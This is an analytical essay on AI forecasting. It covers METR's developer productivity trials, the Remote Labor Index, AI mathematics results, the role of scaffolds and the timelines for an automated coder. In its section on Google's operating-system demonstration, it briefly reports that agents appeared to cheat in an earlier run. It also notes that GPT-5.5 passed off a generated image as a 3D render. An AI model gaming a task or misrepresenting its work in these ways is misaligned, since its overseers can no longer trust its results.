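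Other forecasts are too vague to score. In March 2022 Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". The title contains no date or measure, so people can still defend it by citing tasks that models fail, or dispute it by citing tasks that models have learned since.

Scoring still involves some discretion when the questions are clear. State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review that grades its own forecasts, recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses for its 2025 predictions. Its success rate is 20% if partial hits count for nothing, 45% if they count half and 70% if they count in full.

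The speed of progress also affects many forecasts at once, so a single fast year can make everyone who expected rapid progress look skilled. Cotra overestimated progress on benchmarks in 2025 and underestimated it in mathematics in 2026, with little sign that her general outlook changed in between. A forecaster who always expected faster progress than she did would have looked worse in 2025 and better in 2026.

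Records that cover many years are less vulnerable to this, but they are rare. State of AI Report has graded 69 forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. If partial hits count as half, its yearly score has ranged from 44% to 75% with no upward trend. With only six to ten forecasts a year, luck alone could produce swings of that size. The report scored 75% on products and company behaviour, but 38% each on investment and geopolitics. Its misses were more often wrong about timing than about direction.

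## What deployed systems showed

Most scored forecasts are about tests, whereas Cotra and Piper's claim was about useful systems. Since they wrote, people have used AI on real software, open problems in mathematics and paid freelance projects, and the results haven't always matched the test scores.

### From Auto-GPT to coding agents

In 2023, Auto-GPT could search the web, save files and run code, but it got little done. Two years later, programmers routinely used agents built on the same basic loop. METR (2026) reports that open-source developers increasingly used agents such as Claude Code and Codex during 2025. By February 2026, Claude Code was writing about 4% of all commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

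Better scaffolds explain little of this change, since a simple agent loop did about as well as commercial scaffolds in METR's tests. The idea behind Auto-GPT was probably sound, but the models of 2023 were too weak to make it work. Most of the necessary tools already existed, and agents became useful only once models could use them.

Even here, part of the apparent improvement in the models came from learning to use tools, because developers spent those years training them to call tools and recover from errors.

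### A trial that contradicted the forecasts

Widespread use doesn't prove that a tool saves time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial for METR that tested whether the AI tools available from February to June 2025 saved developers time. The 16 participants regularly contributed to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had worked on them for an average of five years.

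Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each.

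The trial measured the percentage change in completion time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Becker and colleagues adjusted this for task difficulty, using the developers' estimates. They also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The last column of the table applies each figure to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time | Time for a one-hour task |
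|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% slower, so even its favourable end is far from what anyone predicted. The developers were reasonably good at estimating time in general, as their estimates for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and still misjudged it after using it for weeks.

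Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was worse on the tasks they knew best.

The better a developer knows the code, the more often the AI has to be right to save them time. Suppose prompting the AI and checking its answer takes 15 minutes, and a wrong answer means doing the whole job by hand. A developer who needs 30 minutes by hand saves time on average if the AI is right more than half the time, but one who knows the code better and needs only 20 minutes saves time only if it is right more than 75% of the time. In a talk written up as *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025) suggested that AI might have to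 be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers could accept its work without much checking, though the trial didn't measure such a threshold.

Becker also pointed out that benchmarks and projects have different standards for code. Early evidence from the trial's own projects suggested that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution, but left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules. Such code might pass an automatic test, but the project's maintainers would send it back.

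The sixteen developers in METR's study worked on mature projects and can't represent programmers in general. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 96 Google engineers in the summer of 2024, which estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error. The models were older than those in METR's study, so something else must explain the better result, such as the assigned task, the participants or Google's internal tools. Better tools might have changed METR's result too. METR's developers used few tokens per task, and Becker thought Cursor might not have drawn out as much of the models' ability as METR's own benchmark scaffolds, which use far more tokens.

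### A follow-up that lost its best cases

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither interval rules out no effect.

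METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

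For example, suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks. AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't help with the other five, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer holds back four of the tasks on which AI helps, the experiment includes only six tasks and measures a saving of about 8% instead of 25%. As AI becomes more useful, developers hold back more of these tasks.

Some developers also couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a 2026 reanalysis of the same data, starts from an overall speedup of about 6% and finds speedups from 5% to 25% for different tasks and developers. It also reports a 20% speedup based on values deliberately chosen to be on the high side, to show how large the selection effect might be.

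METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, and the evidence somewhat supports this. But the change can't be attributed specifically to tools or to models, because between the two experiments developers got better models, moved from editor assistants to agents that work alone for long stretches, and gained more practice.

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, from February to April 2026, how much AI had increased the speed of their work and the value of what they produced. The two can differ because AI can quickly build a chart or a dashboard that nobody would otherwise have made. The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how the question was worded.

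These figures are probably too high. The respondents put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, but METR's trial measured a slowdown among experienced developers at about that time. Both results could be right, since the populations and measures differ. However, METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower answers than any other group. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of at least 10 times. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

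### Mathematics with and without a proof checker

Mathematics should make it easier to separate the contribution of tools from that of models, because a proof is either valid or not. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which is a silver-medal score, one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into a formal language. For the problems outside geometry, AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

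The Lean proof checker was central to this result because it gave the system its only reliable way to tell valid proofs from ones that merely looked valid. Lean rejected invalid steps during the search, and AlphaProof had also learned from proofs that Lean had accepted.

A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits. Each scored 35 points, enough for gold, without using any outside tools, including the proof checker that had made the earlier silver possible.

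The 2025 results still relied on post-training enhancements, although no software outside the models did any of the mathematics. Both companies had used reinforcement learning to train their models to reason at length, and Google's model explored several lines of argument in parallel before settling on an answer. Comparing the two years shows that training can replace a tool, but not how much each contributed, because the models, methods and time limits all changed.

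The Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 again came from an elaborate system. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they ran for a total of about 880,000 hours, which would take a single agent about a century.

This could mean at least two different things. If the agents worked independently and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the proof, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time, and a proof checker could pick out the success. The system would then have contributed mainly a very large budget. If the agents instead divided the problem and built on one another's partial results, their organisation would matter much more, and a single agent might fail however long it ran.

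The number of agents and the running time don't distinguish between these possibilities. Two comparisons would help: the same model with the same total budget but no coordination, and an older model in the same system of 10,000 agents. Without them, nobody can quantify the agent system's contribution. A much weaker model would probably have failed, since earlier models could also run in large numbers, but this is inferred from general experience, not measured.

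Human ideas may also have contributed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The computer check proves the solution is correct, but it can't show where the approach came from. If a person chose the approach, the agents did less of the creative work than the headline suggests, and the result is weaker evidence about both the model and the system.

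### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do work that people have been paid for. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the benchmark from 240 projects, most of which they bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects cover architecture, product design, animation, music, data analysis and other fields. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

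For each project, an agent gets the client's brief and the files that came with it. Three trained graders then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would reject it, accept it as at least equal to the professional's, or find it better. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects judged at least equal or better. An agent gets no partial credit for meeting most of the requirements.

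Graders have to open the delivered files to judge the work properly. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator instead of rendering the picture from a 3D model, and the 3D model it made was a crude, untextured shape. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that an automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders accepted 6.25%. The automated judge did rank the models in nearly the right order.

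| Published | Best result | Automation rate | Known features of the setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Limit of $30 per project |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | Anthropic's Cowork scaffold |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Claude Code with computer use and a critic, limit of $150 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | High effort setting |

On 240 projects, these rates correspond to 6, 10, 38 and 99 successes. Much besides the model changed between October and July. In the original tests, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, agents worked through either a command line or a graphical interface, and the index counted the better result. By July each model could use both. It had a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor when a task needed one.

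The Center for AI Safety also added a critic, an independent agent that opens the finished files and checks them against the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises its work until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. The center says this improved results but gives no figure.

The early failures suggest it could have been substantial. When the index started, 35.7% of failed projects were incomplete and 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files (some had more than one problem). A critic that opens every file should catch many of these, and a larger budget gives the agent time to fix them. But the most common fault was amateurish quality, found in 45.6% of failures. A critic can point that out, but the model must still be able to draw or design something better.

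The July results also include two models run in nearly the same setup. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%, both in Claude Code with the same additions. Fable 5 had a spending limit three times as high, because its tokens cost more and the center wanted most projects to finish before they reached the limit. The better model probably accounts for most of the difference in scores, but maybe not all of it.

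The latest jump is the hardest to explain. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the new model, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The rise from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 took about ten weeks and is 1.17 in log-odds, more than half as large as the whole rise of 1.99 from October 2025 to July 2026.

If Anthropic tested both models in the same way, the new model accounts for most of this jump. But the table lists only effort levels, not the scaffold or budget behind each score. Digital Matters' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) notes that the new model costs 20% less per token, so a fixed dollar budget would buy 25% more tokens. That alone is unlikely to double a success rate. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 is also better at directing other agents, so a scaffold that allows this would add to the model's advantage.

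These results also limit how far METR's time horizons can be extended to other kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the index didn't fall as projects took people longer. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A forecaster can't derive a 41.3% success rate on these projects from a trend based on software tasks.

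The 41.3% score also does not mean that AI can replace that share of freelancers, because the index leaves out work that requires talking to the client, and every brief in it is complete enough for a professional to finish the job. Real clients often change their minds or leave out something important. Still, agents went from 6 successes to 99 in about a year, which is a large change in what they can do with a clear brief.

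### Revenue has grown faster than output

Customers have paid for these systems much sooner than most forecasters expected, but no comparable change has appeared in total employment or economic output. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay on the blog AI as Normal Technology, cites average economic growth and US unemployment below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

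Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects depends more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. They call AI transformative and don't expect progress to stall. But before a new ability has an economic effect, companies have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, much of the remaining work of putting AI to use must happen inside the companies that buy it, and better scaffolds won't replace that work.

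METR's first trial fits this view. The developers had free access to capable models but still lost time because the AI's work had to meet the standards of an existing project.

Revenue and adoption have grown faster than forecast, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that organisations are slow to change. Programmers in particular adopted the tools without waiting for their employers to reorganise.

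The two positions conflict less than they seem to. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so the $100 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July is less than 0.1% of it. Revenue could double three more times and still be under 1%. Even if customers gained three times what they pay, the gain would be hard to see in national statistics today. Rapid revenue growth is therefore good evidence that people find AI useful, but weak evidence that it has already changed how most companies work.

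The revenue figures do count against the stronger claim that organisations will hold back adoption for decades whatever models can do. So far, though, the fast growth has come largely from uses that are quick to start, such as programming, where someone can begin using an agent in an afternoon. A hospital or a bank may need years to redesign a process around one. Forecasts of fast revenue growth and slow output growth could therefore both be right.

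### Why real-world cases can't isolate the effect of tools

The scaffold experiments held the model fixed, but customers and companies have no reason to do so, because they want the best result and will switch to a better model as soon as one is on sale. Even the Remote Labor Index, which keeps its projects fixed, has changed its scaffold and budget along with the models.

Companies also choose which results to publish. If a company tries 20 ambitious projects, each with a 10% chance of success, it has an 88% chance of having at least one success to announce. Readers who see only the announcement will think the system is much more reliable than it is.

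Announcements about AI agents can leave out important details. Google said, for example, that its agents built an operating system in May 2026 from one prompt at a cost of $916.92. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google had also repeated the work after agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run, and it didn't report how many attempts it had made in total.

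Google used the project to demonstrate a new model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and a new agent product, Antigravity 2.0, which it launched together. The scaffold gave agents specialised roles, including one to prevent cheating. It may have been designed for this one task, in which case it would help less with others. Google released neither the code nor the records of the run, so outsiders can't test the model in a simpler scaffold or check how much the agents copied from existing operating systems. Rabanser and colleagues still count the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. Their conclusion applies to the system as a whole, because such a demonstration can't test its parts separately.

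Even when a company publishes careful measurements, it usually releases several improvements together, which makes their effects hard to separate. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a computer-use benchmark and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75. It updated the Codex scaffold at the same time and said that the two changes together made computer use 1.9 times as fast. But 75 divided by 40 is about 1.9, so the scaffold may have added almost no speed, or the benchmark times may already include its effect. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in the updated scaffold would show which.

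## Arguments for and against another surprise

Companies usually change models and scaffolds together, so nobody knows how much more today's models could do with better scaffolds. People who expect another surprise think they could do much more. Some sceptics expect most further gains to come from new models. Others expect fast progress but think nobody should be surprised by it any more.

### Large gains and unexpected gains

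*AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises a report that an international panel of experts publishes every five years. The panel concluded that few people in 2021 predicted where AI would be today, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the current pace continues.

Continued rapid progress would not necessarily surprise forecasters, because anyone who extends the current trend will expect it. At METR's reported doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. That would surprise a forecaster who still assumes the older seven-month doubling time, which implies roughly a threefold increase. A forecaster who assumes the faster rate would be surprised if the increase were only threefold, because it would mean a sharp slowdown.

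In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters agreed that scores above human level on RE-Bench's day-long research tasks would not change their views much, because many of them already expected AI to saturate the benchmark by 2027. They considered success on month-long, open-ended research projects much more informative.

### Unused ability in existing models

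A capability overhang is ability that existing models have but that current tools, scaffolds and users don't draw out. If the overhang is large, better software could release it suddenly, and forecasters who watch only training budgets would have no warning.

In 2025, critics argued that METR's evaluations could miss such an overhang. They said that METR doesn't specialize in building coding agents, and that dedicated products such as Cursor and Claude Code can get more out of a model. They also argued that an evaluator who puts little work into the scaffold gives false reassurance, while one who puts in a lot ends up competing with the companies and helping to advance the technology.

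METR's defenders replied that it had worked hard to raise scores on its own tasks and that its scaffolds had beaten many commercial ones, though they admitted that some commercial scaffolds did worse on such tests than very basic ones. They said all this work had raised scores less than waiting six months for AI companies to train better models. They saw no clear reason to think that even the best scaffold available three years later would help more than a six-month wait.

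It has become harder for a new scaffold to match the gain from waiting six months for better models. Six months of progress multiplies the time horizon by 1.8 if the doubling time is seven months, but by 3.2 if it is 3.6 months. None of METR's comparisons between scaffolds has found an effect as large as 3.2. However, a team can also improve its scaffold while it waits and then run the new model in it.

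The best evidence for an overhang is AISI's finding that a larger token budget raised the best models' cybersecurity horizons about sevenfold. That is more than six months of progress at either rate, though the two organisations use different tasks. But the gain came from using more tokens on each task, and evaluators who know about this effect can allow for it.

### Training scaffold behaviour into the model

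METR's defenders took one kind of overhang more seriously, because reasoning models had shown that a different kind of post-training could make existing models far more capable, and nobody knew how much was left to gain.

Post-training can also make a scaffold redundant. Suppose a scaffold makes a model write a plan, run tests and review its work. The developer can run the model in this scaffold on thousands of tasks, keep the successful runs and train the next model on them. The new model then plans and tests without being told to, and the scaffold adds little. Chain of thought similarly began as a prompting technique and became part of how developers train reasoning models.

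If a scaffold adds 6 points and training then gives the next model the same 6 points, the scaffold's measured effect falls to zero but the ability remains. The ability also reaches more people, since anyone using the plain model now benefits from a technique that only skilled developers had used before. This is a strong argument against expecting lasting gains from any particular scaffold, but a weak one against fast progress.

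Some gains from tools can't be built into the model, because training can't supply current news or a company's private files. Tools that provide information or access should therefore keep their value longer than scaffolds that organise a model's thinking.

### Models that call themselves

In *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, Zhang (2026) predicts that the "language models" of the near future will be what researchers now call scaffolds. For years, most researchers believed that bigger models would surpass any gains from improving the surrounding software. Zhang thinks that was a good bet at the time, but that models are now so capable that people severely underuse them.

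Zhang's own proposal is the recursive language model, a scaffold in which a model writes code in an interactive session and can call itself from that code. For example, if a collection of contracts is too long for the model's context window, the system could pass each contract to a fresh copy of the model, then collect and compare the answers. The whole system takes in text and returns text, so it fits Zhang's definition of a language model as any probabilistic function from text to text.

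If companies sell such systems as models, it will be harder to tell how much of a gain comes from the model and how much from the scaffold, and progress could become harder to predict. Zhang argues that it has never been easier to build a leading system without expensive training, so an important advance could come from a small group that nobody is watching.

But the essay contains no measurements. Zhang writes that people can compare products such as Claude Code and Codex only by "vibes", but METR tested both against its own scaffolds that same month and found that neither had a large advantage. Zhang also expects the best results to come from training models specifically to call themselves. If that is right, developers will build this scaffold into their models too.

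### Splitting long projects among agents

Cotra thinks there could be another surprise because long projects are easier to divide than short ones. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published in Planned Obsolescence, she points out that a one-hour job, such as fixing a failing test, is hard to split among several people because each step depends on everything before it. A day-long job, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to split. A month-long project divides fairly well, and one that would take a person years nearly always consists of smaller pieces.

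If this is true of most software, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep working on projects of any size. Some agents would plan and assign the work, others would do it, and all of them would keep records thorough enough that no agent would need to understand the whole project.

METR measures a task's difficulty by the time one person would need to do it. A colleague of Cotra's suggested that the calendar time a large team would need might be a better measure. The two have been similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours, but they could differ greatly for longer projects. If team time is the better measure for AI, METR's time horizon should soon grow faster than exponentially.

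Cotra doubts that splitting a project into parts will work completely, because people work better when they understand the whole, and written instructions never capture all of it. Dividing a six-month project into parts that workers could finish without that understanding might take two months.

Her figures give a rough idea of how much time splitting the work could save. The whole project takes six months of full-time work, or about 1,040 hours, and the planning takes two months, or about 350 hours. If the 50% time horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, a single agent will be able to do the whole project in about 17 months. Agents that can split the work need only reach 350 hours, which takes about 11 months, so splitting brings the project forward by about six months. If the planning took only two weeks, the gain would be more than a year. Agents might need less planning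 than people do, since they are cheap to run and can write far more documentation than a human team would have the patience for.

Errors are another obstacle. Suppose a project has 20 pieces, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. The table shows how often all 20 are right if errors are independent and the agent gets one more try whenever a check finds a mistake.

| Check on each piece | Chance that all 20 pieces are right |
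|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Finds half of the mistakes | 59% |
| Finds every mistake | 95% |

Splitting should therefore work best where thorough checks are easy to do, as they are in much of programming. It is much harder to check whether a research question is worth asking. A second model can act as a critic, but it may miss the same mistakes as the first.

### Do several improvements multiply?

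Three improvements that each make a system 1.5 times as good would together make it about 3.4 times as good (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). Someone who adds up three gains of 50% will expect 2.5 times. People who follow each improvement separately may therefore underestimate the total.

Overlap between the gains reduces the combined gain, so each gain in the table is raised to a power equal to the share of it that is new, as Lifland and colleagues did.

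| Share of the second gain that is new | Share of the third gain that is new | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 3.4 |
| Half | Half | 2.25 |
| Half | A quarter | 2.0 |
| None | None | 1.5 |

Gains also multiply only if each applies to the whole job. If three tools each speed up a different third of a project by a factor of 1.5, the whole project goes only 1.5 times as fast.

Even if improvements don't overlap, the fact that their gains multiply is a poor reason to expect a break from the trend. Past gains multiplied too, and the trend already includes them, so a surprise would require more improvements than usual, or bigger ones. A 3.4-fold gain equals about six months of growth at the tenfold yearly rate that METR's latest doubling time implies. A forecaster who extends METR's trend and then multiplies by 3.4 for better scaffolds is probably counting some of the same improvements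 twice.

### Have forecasters caught up?

Forecasters who have revised their expectations upwards should be harder to surprise. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Only 15% of panellists raised their answer by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by that much.

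These revisions are small for nine months of rapid progress, and the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 were still too low. The claim that forecasters have caught up is more convincing when applied to people who follow AI closely. When Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, several other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, including some who generally expect faster progress than she does. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out, she thought 10% was about right again. She considers full automation much more likely within three to five years, but could no longer find a solid trend that ruled it out sooner.

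### The AI Futures Project's timelines

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project updated its forecast for an "automated coder", which it defines as AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest version of the forecast starts from how much AI speeds up programmers today. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so the calculation uses the speed-up minus 1 and assumes that this amount doubles at a steady rate:

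months remaining = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Here *u* is the current speed-up, *U* is the speed-up at which the automated coder arrives, and *D* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for *u*, 20 for *U* and 5 for *D*. The table uses his estimates for *U* and *D*, varies *u*, and starts from August 2026.

| Speed-up now | Where the figure comes from | Months remaining | Arrival |
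|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, based on METR's second developer trial | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff | 13 | September 2027 |

The arrival date shifts by two and a half years depending on a number that researchers have found very hard to measure. The doubling time is also partly a judgment. Anthropic staff reported that their speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo raised this to 3.5 months because one model, Claude Mythos, was ahead of the trend, then settled on five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

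The project's full model also uses revenue and time horizons, and allows for AI speeding up AI research. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, but he chose the inputs for each, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be. He tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs, but acknowledged that he might still have been biased.

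Another of the project's forecasters thought the model was too confident, and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Given those figures, it wouldn't be surprising if an automated coder arrived in 2028, or if there were still none at the start of 2030, which has a 40% chance. All the forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so a delay caused by new laws wouldn't count against them.

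### LEAP's open forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers LEAP's newest survey, which is about the possible benefits of AI, such as longer lives. The panel's latest forecasts of AI capabilities are from the spring of 2026. The public's median date for AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2037, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2030 for experts.

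All three dates look late. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of three hours in May 2026. From there, the horizon would have reached eight hours around October if it doubled every 3.6 months, and would reach eight hours by early March 2027 even if it doubled every seven months. However, METR's change of tasks may make the outcome hard to judge.

The panel expects artificial general intelligence much later than the AI Futures Project does. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If they do, the median date for that agreement is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance of agreement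 by 2039, so agreement by 2029 would surprise most of the experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also reports forecasts made in May and June. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as restricting a first release because Anthropic had already released them. A restriction in 2027 would be earlier than the median expert expected, but not shocking.

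The experts also forecast cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Their median forecasts for 2028 were $35 billion if AI progresses slowly and $50 billion if it progresses rapidly. Losses roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, and the same growth would bring them to about $43 billion in 2028, halfway between the two forecasts. It would be hard to tell from losses of that size whether AI had progressed slowly or rapidly.

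### Forecasts due within months

AI Digest's survey for 2026 covers benchmark scores, revenue, the speed-up from AI and public opinion, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Its questions are about the end of the year, so most answers will be known early in 2027. Respondents to the previous survey were about right on benchmarks, so a large error on benchmarks this time would be the clearest sign that progress had differed from what close followers of AI expect. Respondents underestimated revenue in 2025 and have since seen by how much, so underestimating it again would suggest a lasting bias.

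Anthropic's forecast for late 2026 or early 2027 is much bolder. According to Redwood Research, the predicted AI would exceed the most capable people at a wide range of tasks and work alone for hours, days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Redwood puts the chance of such AI arriving on time at about 6%, so its arrival would be a surprise to Redwood in the strict sense. If it doesn't arrive by then, Anthropic will have expected too much.

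### Forecasts with and without tools

One set of open forecasts separates the contribution of tools. For *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built CUSP, a collection of forecasting questions. They asked six AI models to predict the best future scores, with and without tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. GPT-5.4 gave the highest forecasts for 2027.

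| Date | GPT-5.4, without tools | GPT-5.4, with tools | All six models, without tools | All six models, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 (actual best scores) | 56.8% | 64.7% | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| April 2027 | 72% | 78% | 64–72% | 72–78% |
| October 2027 | 74% | 82% | 62–74% | 73–82% |

The gap between the scores with and without tools was 7.9 points in April 2026, and GPT-5.4's forecasts imply a gap of 6 points in April 2027 and 8 in October 2027. In log-odds, the gap grows from 0.33 in April 2026 to 0.47 in October 2027, so under these forecasts tools become somewhat more valuable even as the scores without them rise. The other models' forecasts imply gaps of 5 to 16 points in October 2027.

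These forecasts deserve little trust. DeepSeek R1 predicted that the best score without tools would fall from 64% to 62% between April and October 2027, but a record can't fall. For scientific advances made after its training cutoff, GPT-5.4 typically predicted dates 6.5 months too late. It answered 49% of yes-or-no questions correctly, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. In a smaller experiment, letting it search for information from before the cutoff didn't significantly improve either type of prediction for these later advances.

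The models have also underestimated AI progress. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, and Wu and colleagues asked the six models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed that level in May, earlier than any of them had predicted.

A score above 82% with tools in October 2027 would exceed all six forecasts, but the range of those forecasts isn't a confidence interval, and progress only slightly faster than GPT-5.4 predicted would be enough to exceed it. The gap between scores with and without tools is a better test of whether the effect of tools was surprising. If the best scores were 88% without tools and 89% with them, every model would have underestimated progress and overestimated how much tools would add.
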